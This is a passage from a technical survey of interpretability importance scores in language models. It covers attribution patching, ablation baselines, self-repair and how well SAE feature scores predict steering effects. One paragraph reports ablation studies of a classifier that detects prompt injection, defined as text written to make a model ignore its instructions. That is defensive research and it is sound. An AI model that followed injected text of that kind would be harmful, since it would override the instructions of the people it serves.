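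These scores require one forward pass per text, and probe weights also require training a classifier. Attribution patching multiplies the change in a feature by the output's response to it, but these scores leave out the output's response. The class-mean difference, for example, measures only the average change. If one feature differs by 5.0 between the classes but the output doesn't respond to it, and another differs by 0.5 but moves the logit difference by 4 per unit, the class-mean difference scores the first feature ten times higher. Attribution patching gives them scores of 0 and 2.0 in absolute value.

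The label usually describes the text, whereas the $m$ in a causal score describes the model's output. A feature can correlate perfectly with a concept in texts where the model's answer does not depend on that concept.

### The scores side by side

The table lists the compute needed for one prompt or one pair of prompts, unless noted otherwise. $L$ is the number of layers and $Z$ is the number of steps.

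| Score | Units | Passes needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing the full state | Layers | 1 forward per layer | Intervention |
| Removing a layer's addition | Layers, also smaller components | 1 forward per part, over the whole test set if the measure is accuracy | Intervention |
| Causal tracing | Layer states, attention and MLP outputs | 2 forward, plus 1 per layer and token position | Intervention |
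| Gradient times full state (*ScopeSAE*) | Layers | 1 forward, 1 backward | Gradient |
| Gradient times addition (GateProbe) | Layers | 1 forward, 1 backward | Gradient |
| Block influence | Layers, attention or MLP halves | 1 forward | Neither |
| Layer probe accuracy | Layers | 1 forward per text, plus training | Neither |
| Activation patching | Any part or edge, including features | 2 forward, plus 1 per part or edge | Intervention |
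| Attribution patching | Any part or edge, including features | 2 forward, 1 backward | Gradient |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | Any part or edge, including features | About $Z$ forward and backward | Gradient |
| Integrated gradients, activations | Any part or edge, including features | About $Z \times L$ forward and backward | Gradient |
| AtP\* | Heads' queries, keys, values and outputs; MLP neurons | Under 4 forward, about $L$ backward | Gradient, with attention recomputed |
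| RelP | Any part or edge except queries and keys | 2 forward, 1 backward | Modified gradient |
| Direct logit attribution | Parts and features that write to the final state | 1 forward | Neither |
| Information flow routes | Edges | 1 forward | Neither |
| Correlation, class-mean difference | Features, neurons | 1 forward per text | Neither |
| Probe weight | Features, neurons | 1 forward per text, plus training | Neither |

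## What an importance score can prove in principle

The definition of an SAE implies an algebraic relation between a layer's attribution score and the scores of its features. This relation therefore holds in every model, and it limits what a researcher can infer from a low layer score.

### A layer's score as a signed sum

Under attribution patching, a layer's score is the sum of the scores of its features and its error term, because the bias $b$ is the same on both prompts and drops out. If one feature scores +3.0, another −2.8 and the error term +0.1, the layer scores only +0.3. It would rank below a layer whose only active feature scores +0.5, even though changing the +3.0 feature alone should move the output ten times as far as changing the whole layer. *ScopeSAE*, which picks a layer by its gradient score before training an SAE there, could miss such a layer.

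A high layer score is more informative than a low one. If a layer scores 3.0, the absolute scores of its features and error term must add up to at least 3.0, so something in the layer has a substantial score. A low layer score doesn't guarantee that the scores within the layer are small.

The sum rule holds whether or not the SAE is any good. With random directions in place of the learned ones, the error term would absorb whatever they missed and the sum would still come out right. Scores that add up correctly are therefore no evidence that the dictionary has found the model's own variables. (If the comparison value is a state of all zeros instead of a second prompt, the bias no longer cancels and needs a term of its own.)

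### Opposition that comes from the choice of axes

Opposed scores for two features don't necessarily mean that two mechanisms are working against each other. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that when a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts add up, to first order, to the effect of patching the whole state. This is a version of the sum rule. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the other parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction.

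Their example has a state with two coordinates, and the output rises by 1 for each unit increase in either. The counterfactual prompt raises the first coordinate by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so patching the whole state raises the output by 1. Patching only along a direction 22.5 degrees from the first axis raises the output by 1.207, and patching only along the perpendicular direction lowers it by 0.207. Nothing in the network opposes the change. The output falls in the perpendicular case because that patch lowers the second coordinate by 0.354, while the tilted patch raises it by the same amount.

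The same could be true of the features at +3.0 and −2.8. We can check whether they ever change separately on natural prompts. If some prompts change the first but not the second, the layer's score on those prompts should be large, and the opposition is a fact about how the model behaves. If the two always change together in fixed proportion, we can't tell from the activations whether the opposition is real or created by the dictionary's axes.

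This matters most for directions that researchers train to have a large effect. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that patching along it makes the model give the counterfactual answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz applied it to the final state of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on movie reviews. Patching along the trained direction moved the output three times as far as replacing the whole state did. The training objective rewarded ever larger effects. When they changed only the objective, so that it targeted the effect of replacing the whole state, the trained direction's effect came close to that target across fourteen models. An effect larger than the whole layer's is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a direction isolates a concept more cleanly.

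Real contributions often oppose each other, though. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that thousands of components push down the logit of any token in any context, and that for a randomly chosen token the downward pushes are about as large in total as the upward ones. In GPT-2, about half of this is a constant that each component writes regardless of position, and counterfactual patching leaves that constant out.

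Splitting a layer into smaller parts doesn't end cancellation either, since one part can help along one path and hurt along another. Kramár and colleagues looked at the neurons whose importance plain attribution patching had underestimated most and GradDrop had recovered. In two of the three most prominent cases, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect.

### Where the sum breaks down

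The sum rule is a statement about gradient estimates. It fails for actual ablations whenever the output depends on a combination of features. Suppose a layer holds two features with activations 2 and 3, the output measure is their product, and we set activations to zero. (The layer has no bias or error term.)

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum of the two | Whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
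| Attribution patching | −6 | −6 | −12 | −12 |
| Exact ablation | −6 | −6 | −12 | −6 |
| Integrated gradients, both features together | −3 | −3 | −6 | −6 |

Attribution patching gives the exact effect of ablating each feature, but its scores add up to twice the effect of ablating the layer. Integrated gradients give the correct total for the layer, but the score of −3 is not the effect of ablating either feature. No set of scores can match both the individual effects and the joint effect here, because the individual effects add up to twice the joint one.

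Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, give the general form of the error. If $\delta$ is the change in activation, the true effect differs from the estimate by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} (\nabla^2 m)\,\delta$$

plus a smaller remainder, where $\nabla^2 m$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure. Patching several parts at once brings in cross terms, one for each pair. In the example, the cross term is $(-2) \times 1 \times (-3) = +6$, which takes −12 to the correct −6. None of this shows up when a researcher scores one part at a time, and computing every cross term takes work that grows with the square of the number of parts.

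Zhang and Wang also propose a warning sign: the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the estimate. In the example, this ratio is 0 for each feature and 0.5 for the layer, whose estimate is off by half its own size. The ratio has to be computed using the whole network, because they found that the curvature of the output was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of a neuron's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it.

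Taking absolute values also breaks the sum. The absolute values of +3.0, −2.8 and +0.1 add up to 5.9, while the layer's absolute score is 0.3. Averaging signed scores over many prompts keeps the sum exact. If a researcher averages absolute scores instead, the layer's average can be far below the total for its features and error term, but never above it.

### What activation statistics leave open

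*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that correlations, class-mean differences and probe weights do not in general determine an intervention's effect.

Observations on natural prompts show how the output behaves only for the activations those prompts produce. If an intervention moves the activation in a direction along which natural activations never vary, these observations are compatible with an effect of any size, whether it raises or lowers the output.

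Correlations and probe weights can't always determine how steering will change a model's output. Suppose two prompts have activations $(1, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$ and outputs 1 and 3. The output could be $x_1$, $x_1 + 5x_2$ or $x_1 - 5x_2$, since all three fit both prompts perfectly. Steering by one unit along the second coordinate would change the output by 0, +5 or −5, respectively. Every correlation and probe weight is the same in all three cases because they are computed from the same activations and outputs.

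The proof does this for any model. Let $V$ be the set of directions that can be built from differences between natural activations, let $x_1$ now be one such activation, and let $\zeta$ be any vector perpendicular to $V$. The function

$$m_\zeta(x) = m(x) + \zeta \cdot (x - x_1)$$

gives the same output as the real one on every natural activation. But an intervention whose average edit is $\bar{u}$ has an effect that differs by $\bar{u} \cdot \zeta$. Unless $\bar{u}$ lies entirely within $V$, some choice of $\zeta$ produces any number one likes.

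How often this applies depends on the data. A sample of $n$ prompts can span at most $n - 1$ directions. Guo and colleagues compared prompts within groups of at most eleven, so nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions those prompts spanned. A very large and varied sample might span every direction, in which case the theorem would not rule anything out. The theorem also assumes that nothing else is known about the response. Anyone who has the model's weights can compute the gradient, which determines the first-order effect on the prompts at hand.

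The argument does not depend on the activations coming from an SAE. A probe trained on a whole layer has the same limitation, so the problem is the kind of score rather than the unit being scored.

### Why a correlation gives the wrong size

Even when the data cover every direction, a statistical prediction can be far off. Guo and colleagues compare two numbers for a planned edit $\Delta$ to an activation $H$. One is the change $\rho$ that a fitted line predicts, which is the slope of the output against the feature multiplied by the average edit. The other is the first-order effect,

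$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H) \cdot \nabla m(H)\right].$$

The gap between them splits exactly into three terms:

$$\rho - \alpha = \underbrace{s}_{\text{Stein residual}} + \underbrace{c}_{\text{omitted variable}} - \underbrace{e}_{\text{edit–gradient covariance}}.$$

They give a small example in which each term alone produces the gap. The last column below gives the exact average effect of the edit.

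| Natural activations | Output | Edit | $\rho$ | $\alpha$ | Term responsible | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | $x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | $s = -2$ | 4 |
| $(X, X)$ | Second coordinate | Add 1 to the first coordinate | 1 | 0 | $c = 1$ | 0 |
| 0 or 2, equally often | $x^2/4$ | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | $e = -0.5$ | −0.5 |

The Stein residual comes from curvature. The line through the points of $x^3$ at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$ has slope 1, but the curve has slope 3 at both points.

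The omitted-variable term is the one most likely to mislead someone choosing features to steer. In $H = (X, X)$, the two coordinates are equal on every natural input, but the output depends only on the second. A line fitted to the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, with slope 1, yet raising that coordinate by 1 does not change the output. The same problem could arise with two SAE features that always fire together, or with one feature at two token positions if the probe reads one position and the edit changes the other.

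The edit–gradient covariance is nonzero when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity to it vary together across prompts. Steering adds the same amount on every prompt, so this term is zero. Ablation removes whatever activation is present, which may be large on some prompts and zero on most, so the term can be nonzero.

In the last row of the table, the fitted line gives exactly the right answer and the gradient overstates the effect by a factor of two. The formula alone therefore can't settle how accurate correlations are, because it measures the distance from the first-order effect, which is itself an approximation when the edit is large. Experiments are needed to find out how large the gap is in real models and which number is closer to the truth, and Guo and colleagues tested both.

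### Scoring one part at a time

An exact ablation avoids these approximations, but OR and AND gates can still make it misleading. Let $A$ and $B$ be two parts with activations $a$ and $b$, both equal to 1 on the prompt and 0 when ablated. An OR gate with an output of 4 is then $4(a + b - ab)$, and an AND gate is $4ab$.

| Case | Ablate $A$ | Ablate $B$ | Ablate both | Gradient estimate for both |
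|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| AND | −4 | −4 | −4 | −8 |

Like single ablations, the gradient estimate gives both parts of an OR gate a score of zero. For an AND gate, both methods assign the whole effect to each part, so adding up the scores from either method counts the behaviour twice.

Ablating the coarser unit can be safer here. If $A$ and $B$ are features in the same layer, ablating the layer gives the correct −4 in both cases, while ablating features one at a time shows no effect under OR. If they are in different layers, ablating either layer alone also misses the redundancy.

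The missing information is the interaction, which is the joint effect minus the two single effects. It is −4 under OR and +4 under AND. Testing every pair is feasible for the 156 heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small, which form about 12,000 pairs. A dictionary of 34 million features has nearly 600 trillion pairs, which is too many to test. Some redundancies also involve three or more parts, and pairwise tests can miss them.

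Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that no single-part score can solve this problem. They construct a model with a backup that does nothing until another part fails, and an irrelevant part that never does anything. In the intact model, both have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, so every score built from those quantities must rate them equally.

Their remedy is to remove a known set of parts first and measure how much each remaining part's ablation effect grows. They prove that the change in the effect equals the sum of the interactions of every order between that part and the removed set. This takes only two runs per candidate on each prompt, but the researcher has to know which parts to remove. On the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 Small, whose backup heads earlier researchers had already identified, the method separated backups from other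 heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best score from the intact model was 0.67.

### Self-repair

Compensation by backup heads is one form of self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter language model with values from other prompts. On most of their factual prompts, and in most layers, the leading token's logit dropped by less than the layer's direct contribution to it. One would expect a drop at least as large as that contribution, since later layers lose an input too.

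The difference arose because a later attention layer contributed more, and late MLP blocks, which normally push the leading token's logit down, pushed it down less. The attention response gave the Hydra effect its name, after the monster that grows new heads. At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches units off during training. Earlier researchers had suspected that models learn such backups from dropout.

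McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show how little we can infer from a zero effect when a part is ablated. A part $x$ normally carries the value $u$, and the output is $x$ plus the response of a later part. If the later part always outputs $-x$, it cancels $x$, and the output is 0 whether or not $x$ is ablated. If the later part outputs nothing while $x$ is intact and $u$ when $x$ is ablated, it replaces the missing value, and the output is always $u$.

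Some repair comes from normalisation rather than from a backup. Removing a part can shrink the final vector, and the last normalisation step divides by that vector's size, so every other contribution grows. If the size falls from 10 to 9, the rest grows by 11%. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) isolated this effect in a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where no other component's output could change in response.

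The amount of repair also varies with model size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated the heads that retrieve the right name in the Mary-and-John task in six Pythia models, and compared the models at the point where the ablated heads' own lost contribution was 0.5 logits. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network more than made up for the loss, leaving the logit difference about 0.05 above normal. In the largest, with 12 billion, the logit difference ended about 0.38 below normal. Because the same lost contribution produces different ablation scores in models of different sizes, those scores are not directly comparable.

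Much of the difference came from heads that lower the logit of whichever name the model is about to predict. They subtracted about 1.1 logits in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest. When the retrieval heads fail, these heads suppress the correct name less, so its logit partly recovers.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair in general works this way, by releasing an opposition that was already there. In four models that judged statements true or false, they changed one or two key neurons in steps instead of deleting them. If a backup switches on, its response should stay flat and then jump. Of 81 later directions that the neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably, and their responses instead followed roughly straight lines. Fifty-two of those 68 worked against the key neurons.

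Scoring the intact model can give an opposing part a negative score because that part is active, but it can't detect a fully dormant backup, as Gong and colleagues prove. Both kinds of part may occur. When Gupta and colleagues ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, the network restored 0.97 logits, of which 0.32 came from the suppressing heads and 0.51 from the remaining heads and MLP blocks. The 0.51 logits could include the effect of other parts that only reduced their opposition, so they don't show how much dormant backups contribute.

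### What each level of score supports

If ablating a component changes the output, something that affects the output passes through that component, but the ablation doesn't show what it is or whether the component computed it. Ablating a feature can give more specific evidence, that the output responds to a shift along one learned direction. But that direction comes from the dictionary, so it may not match a variable in the model's computation.

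Even perfect importance scores for features or components do not determine what a model computes. For example, a model might compute the AND gate $4ab$ or the sum $4a + 4b - 4$, where $a$ and $b$ are each 1 when that part is active and 0 when it is off. When both parts are active, both formulas give an output of 4, the same gradients, and an effect of −4 for ablating either part. They differ only when both parts are off, where the gate gives 0 and the sum gives −4. A researcher who wants to know which one the model computes has to change both parts together, or find inputs on which neither is active, and compare the output with both formulas.

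## Tests of whether layer and component scores predict ablation effects

An importance score that is quick to compute helps researchers choose what to ablate only if it ranks parts in roughly the same order as ablation does. To check this, researchers compute the score for many parts, ablate the same parts one at a time, and compare the two rankings. They usually use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Published values for heads, blocks and connections range from about −0.4 to above 0.9. Much of that variation seems to depend on whether the score estimates the effect of the same change to the model that the ablation makes.

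### A score built around the ablation

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, report some of the closest agreement between scores and ablation effects. Their interaction score measures how strongly a component (a head, an MLP block or the token embedding) affects the later heads and MLP blocks that read its output. For a later head, the score is the standard deviation, across earlier tokens, of the component's contribution to the match score between the query and each token. They use the standard deviation because adding the same amount to every match score would leave the attention weights unchanged. For a later MLP block, the score is the size of the component's contribution to the inputs of the block's neurons. Summing over all later heads gives each component an attention score, and summing over all later MLP blocks gives it an MLP score. Both need only forward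 passes.

To test the attention score, Chen and colleagues subtracted the component's output from what later attention layers read, while later MLP blocks still received it. To test the MLP score, they did the reverse. They measured the rise in perplexity on 200 held-out sentences. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty.) For 156 components in Pythia-6.9B, the rank correlation between score and perplexity rise within a layer averaged 0.86 for the attention score and 0.90 for the MLP score. Across five Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the correlation ranged from 0.72 to 0.86 for the attention score and from 0.86 to 0.96 for the MLP score.

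Comparing components within one layer is a stricter test than pooling components from all layers, because the same later parts of the network receive output from every component compared. But each within-layer correlation rests on only five components, chosen to cover the range of scores in that layer. Five well-separated components are easier to rank than all 33 heads and blocks of a Pythia-6.9B layer. The effects also spanned four to five orders of magnitude, so even a rough score could get much of the ranking right.

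The score is also closely related to the ablation, because it measures how much the inputs of later parts would change if the component's output disappeared, and the ablation removes that output from exactly those inputs. The high correlation shows that bigger disturbances do more damage to text prediction in general. It doesn't show that the score can find the parts behind a particular behaviour, since the formula contains no measure of the model's output.

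### Direct contributions predict patching poorly

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, found almost the opposite result with direct attribution in reward models. Developers use these models, which rate responses with a single number, to train chatbots. The last step in a reward model is a dot product between the final state and a fixed vector, so each attention or MLP block's direct contribution to the rating can be computed in the same way as direct logit attribution.

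Nadaf compared these contributions with the effects of noising. He took two responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one not, and ran the model on the preferred response while replacing one block's activations with those from the other response. He did this for all 64 attention and MLP blocks in two reward models with 8 billion parameters each.

| Pair used | Skywork-Reward | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
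| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the helpfulness pair in Skywork-Reward, the last three MLP blocks had the largest direct contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 units of reward), but patching them had almost no effect. Patching had the largest effects at the first two MLP blocks (30.31 and 11.53) and the first attention block (6.09).

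Unlike patching, direct attribution leaves out a block's indirect effects through later blocks and other token positions. An early block affects the rating mostly through these indirect effects.

Nadaf also suggests that late blocks have small patching effects because parallel paths compensate for them. Compensation can't explain the small effect of the last MLP block, since only a normalisation step and the dot product come after it. A block that adds nearly the same amount to both responses would produce this pattern, as block B did in the worked example.

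The patching results also have problems. The two responses in a helpfulness pair differed by 6.4 units on average, so an effect of 30 units is far larger than swapping the responses should cause. The patch to the first block probably pushed the model into a state it never normally reaches. Each correlation also comes from a single pair of responses, and a few extreme blocks can shift the correlation. For ArmoRM on correctness, the Pearson correlation was +0.42, while the rank correlation was +0.125. The study gives good reason not to substitute direct contributions for patching, but it can't establish how much the two disagree on typical inputs.

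Chen and colleagues found a similar gap when they moved from interaction scores to a specific task. For the Mary-and-John sentences in GPT-2 Small, they started from each part's direct contribution to the answer and passed the credit back to the earlier parts that feed it. Heads in layer 0 received large shares. To see why, the researchers repeated the procedure on control sentences in which no name appears twice. One layer-0 head supplied 13.9% of the credit flowing into the heads that suppress the repeated name, and 14.4% on the controls. The share from a layer-3 head that earlier patching experiments had identified as a detector of repeated names fell from 4.4% to 0.2%. Credit alone ranked the layer-0 head well above the layer-3 head, although the layer-0 head's contribution had little to do with the task. Telling the two heads apart required matching control prompts, as counterfactual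 patching does.

### The baseline has to match too

Zero, mean and counterfactual ablation remove different things, so a score that accounts for every path to the output can still predict the effect of a different ablation from the one being tested. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, measured how much this matters in flyvis, a network small enough to test completely. Flyvis is a non-transformer network whose connections follow the wiring diagram of the fruit fly's visual system, and its developers trained it to estimate motion in video. It has 604 classes of connection, each linking one type of cell to another with one adjustable strength.

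Dhawan ablated every class separately in ten trained copies of the network, so the results don't depend on which parts he chose to sample. He measured the responses to a moving striped pattern and to a pattern whose light and dark stripes swap as it moves. For each ablation, he replaced the connection's signal with zero, its average over other videos (the held-out mean), or its value on the other pattern. He then compared the effects with scores from attribution patching and integrated gradients, each computed for one particular replacement. The table gives the rank correlations for the two responses.

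| Score computed for | Ablation performed | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.90, 0.89 | 0.78, 0.61 |
| Zero | Held-out mean | 0.19, 0.06 | 0.12, 0.01 |
| Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.88, 0.86 | 0.57, 0.39 |
| Zero | Counterfactual | 0.28, −0.03 | 0.22, −0.06 |
| Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 0.81, 0.76 | 0.64, 0.12 |

Attribution patching predicts ablation effects well only when it uses the same baseline as the ablation. Like block B, a connection that carries a steady signal matters only under zero ablation. Mismatched baselines distort the ranking of important connections as well as negligible ones. Among the connections with the largest measured effects, matching the baseline raised the correlation between predicted and measured effects from 0.13 to 0.78.

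A score whose baseline doesn't match the ablation can still produce a useful shortlist. When one connection is drawn at random from the 20 with the largest measured effects under held-out mean ablation and another from the rest, attribution patching with a zero baseline ranks the first higher about 93% of the time, compared with 97% for the matched version. Its top 20 includes about 10 of the true top 20, and the matched version's includes about 13. A researcher who plans to ablate a long list of candidates anyway loses little by using the wrong baseline, but the sizes of the scores don't indicate how large the effects of that ablation will be.

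Integrated gradients did worse than the single gradient in every matched comparison, although it is supposed to be more accurate. This is probably because Dhawan changed all 604 connections together along the path, so the scores divide up a joint effect, while each ablation removed only one connection. The second response was also very small in most copies of the network, which makes its relative effects unstable.

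Mean ablation can also mislead if the average comes from the input being tested. Dhawan searched for small sets of connections that could reproduce the network's responses on at least six of eight videos. When the ablated connections kept their average signal from the same video, the search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, typically with four or five connections. Only three of those sets contained any path from the light receptors to the output. The rest could not have processed the video, so they must have relied on information in the averages.

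When the remaining connections were set to zero instead, the same kind of search failed in all ten copies, even with 60 connections. Keeping the connections with the largest measured effects passed the test only after a median of 320 of the 604 were included. Those rankings came from ablating connections one at a time, which doesn't show which connections depend on each other. A score that predicted these effects perfectly without running the ablations would have produced the same rankings, so it would have done no better.

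### Choosing a layer for each token

There is less evidence on whole layers, the coarsest case. Zeng and colleagues compared three rules for choosing the most important layer for each token in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with layers 3 to 11 as candidates. The first rule measures how far the next token's log-probability drops after zeroing a layer's full state, and the second measures the drop after removing only what the layer adds. The third uses *ScopeSAE*'s gradient score. They trained an SAE on the states each rule selected.

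| Rule | Tokens assigned to layer 3 | Change in loss with the SAE | Interpretable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero the full state | 100% | +0.107 | 3,353 |
| Delete the layer's addition | 17.5% | −0.117 | 5,040 |
| Gradient times full state | 15.4% | −0.197 | 5,319 |

The change in loss measures how much worse the model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original state. A negative change means the model predicts better.

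Zeroing the full state picked the earliest candidate layer for every token. Zeng and colleagues explain that zeroing an early state destroys all the computation after it, so early layers always look most important. A simpler explanation may be that the candidates tied. They used one extra run per layer, which suggests that they zeroed the state at every token position at once. Llama's layers have no bias terms, so an all-zero state stays at zero through every later layer, and the model gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, whichever layer is zeroed. All nine candidates would then have the same score, and a rule that picks the maximum would often return the first one on the list.

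Under either explanation, the result doesn't show which layer matters for a given token. The gradient score, which Zeng and colleagues derived as an estimate of the effect of zeroing the full state, also failed to predict that effect. Exact ablation selected layer 3 every time, whereas the score's selections were spread over all nine layers.

They conclude instead that the gradient score isolates a layer's own contribution more precisely than either ablation does, because removing a layer changes everything downstream, whereas the gradient comes from an undisturbed run. But the score multiplies the gradient by the whole state, including what earlier layers added, so deleting only the layer's addition comes closer to isolating its contribution.

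Their evidence for the claim is the quality of the SAE. The gradient score led to the lowest loss and the most features, which is a practical reason to use it for selecting training data, but a better SAE doesn't show that the score predicted the effect of removing a layer more accurately. They also note that the gradient score and the deletion rule assign tokens to the nine layers in broadly similar proportions. This is weak evidence that the two rules agree about individual tokens, because choosing at random would give each layer about 11% of the tokens, and the gradient score gave each between 8% and 18%.

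### When the ablation is the faulty measurement

All of these comparisons judge scores against ablation results, which can themselves be wrong. Huang (2026) reports in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* that some existing code for ablating attention heads didn't ablate them.

In GPT-2 Small, each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64 numbers. The attention block joins them into a list of 768 and multiplies that list by a matrix, which mixes the heads. Removing one head requires zeroing its 64 numbers before this multiplication. The code instead zeroed 64 numbers after it, which removed part of every head's contribution.

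Huang ran both versions on all 144 heads and measured the log-probability of the right word as the model continued a repeated sequence of four words. The effects of the two versions had a Pearson correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. In the smaller model DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001. A researcher who tested a good importance score against the faulty ablation would have concluded that the score was useless.

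Her first requirement for a causal claim is therefore to verify what the intervention removes. She also asks for a continuous outcome measure that is not already near its minimum or maximum, and for a comparison with matched control heads on data not used to choose the heads.

Accuracy is often too close to 0% or 100% to measure an ablation's effect well. GPT-2 Small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the arithmetic problems that Huang used as a comparison task. No ablation can lower an accuracy of zero, and when accuracy is near 100%, an ablation needs a large effect to change an answer. Log-probability still varied on both tasks.

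For the control test, she chose the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying examples and measured their effects on the other half. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. For sets of five random heads the average was 0.029, and for random heads from the same layers it was 0.051. None of 1,000 random sets matched the chosen heads' average. The ranking of all 144 heads was also nearly the same on both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

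It is less certain that those heads matter specifically for copying. Their effect was 0.139 larger on copying than on arithmetic, but about 8% of the random sets showed a gap at least that large. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task, the gap shrank to 0.056, and 27% of random sets had a gap at least as large. In DistilGPT2, the gap was 0.492, and no random set reached it. All of these experiments used zero ablation, so part of the effect could come from putting the model into an unnatural state.

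### Top-ranked parts without a control

Many comparisons of importance scores lack a control. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied a 12-layer classifier that detects prompt injection, meaning text written to make a language model ignore its instructions. They scored each attention head by its direct contribution to the classification, by its share of the residual stream, and by a combination of the two. For each score, they ablated the six highest-scoring heads and tested the classifier on 30,000 prompts, about a third of which were attacks.

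The combined score worked best for heads chosen on correctly detected attacks. Ablating the heads it chose reduced correct detections by 257, compared with 161 for direct contribution and 117 for residual share. The order of the scores changed for heads chosen on correctly cleared benign prompts. Under every score, ablating these heads reduced correct benign verdicts by at most 9 and correct attack detections by between 130 and 273, even though the heads should have mattered most for recognising benign prompts. Bouger and colleagues conclude that the combined score finds heads with a causal role. They did not ablate six random heads for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of these small effects comes from the choice of heads.

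*SCALPEL* includes a wider comparison, with the same gap. Fu and colleagues used each of eight importance methods to pick ten components in Llama-3.2-1B, corrupted those components with noise, and measured the loss of accuracy on five tasks. Averaged over the tasks, accuracy fell by 11 to 16 percentage points for every method. Mutual information, which involves no intervention, did as well as attribution patching, at 16 points each. Corrupting the components picked by causal tracing caused the largest drop on the Mary-and-John task, 38 points, but had no effect on moral reasoning.

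The design makes it hard to treat these numbers as tests of prediction. The researchers tuned the settings separately for each method, rewarding large drops on the target task and good performance elsewhere, so the methods didn't all apply the same ablation. The test sets held only 20 to 40 examples per task, so a difference of five points can be one or two answers. On the Mary-and-John task, the noise raised perplexity on ordinary text from 11.1 to between 20 and 210, depending on the method. Much of the lost accuracy there probably came from general damage to the model, and adding noise to ten randomly chosen components might have caused similar damage.

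## Tests of whether feature scores predict intervention effects

Researchers test feature scores, like scores for heads and blocks, by comparing them with the measured effects of interventions. The intervention is usually ablation or steering, where steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations. Scores that use the model's gradient have predicted the effects of small interventions well. Scores that use only activations and labels, or only the feature's direction, have done much worse and often had the wrong sign.

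### Gradients against fitted lines

Guo and colleagues proved that statistics of natural activations can't in general determine an intervention's effect. They also measured how far off such statistics are in practice, using one SAE for each of four language models (GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B). They used eleven tasks, including naming a country's capital, giving a word's last letter, two-digit subtraction and the Mary-and-John task, and measured the log-probability of the correct answer.

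For each feature, they compared the gradient estimate from attribution patching with a prediction from a probe. The probe was a straight line fitted to predict the log-probability from the projection of the last token's activation onto the feature's direction. They fitted the line separately within groups of prompts that shared an answer and a length, because a line fitted to a whole task would mostly have measured differences between answers and lengths.

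The first test covered the ten features per task with the steepest probe slopes, 380 feature-task pairs in total. Each intervention steered along one feature by a quarter of the standard deviation of natural activations in that direction. The gradient predicted the sign of the effect correctly for all 380 pairs, and the typical ratio of actual to predicted effect was 1.00. The probe's slope was typically 130 to 400 times too large, and its sign was wrong for 21% to 50% of pairs, depending on the model.

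The gradient's result is near-perfect mostly because the steps were so small. They typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, and any smooth function is almost a straight line over such a short distance. The size of the probe's error is more informative.

Ablation is a harder test because it removes a feature's whole activation. Guo and colleagues ablated single features at every token position except the first and left the SAE's error term in place. The table shows how often each prediction had the right sign and how well it correlated with the measured effects within a task.

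| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Correlation, gradient | Correlation, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The probe scores below chance partly because a prediction of "no change" counted as a wrong sign. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no change for any feature that is inactive there. Probes fitted to averages over all positions rarely have this problem, but their signs still disagreed with the gradient's for about half the features on the two Gemma models, about 35 to 40% on GPT-2 and 16% on Llama. The gradient therefore does predict better than the probe, but by less than the first two columns suggest.

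The gradient's correlations of about 0.6 on the Gemma models also show that a prediction can have the right sign but poorly estimate the size of the effect. The gradient is more reliable for telling whether a feature helps or hurts than for ranking features by effect.

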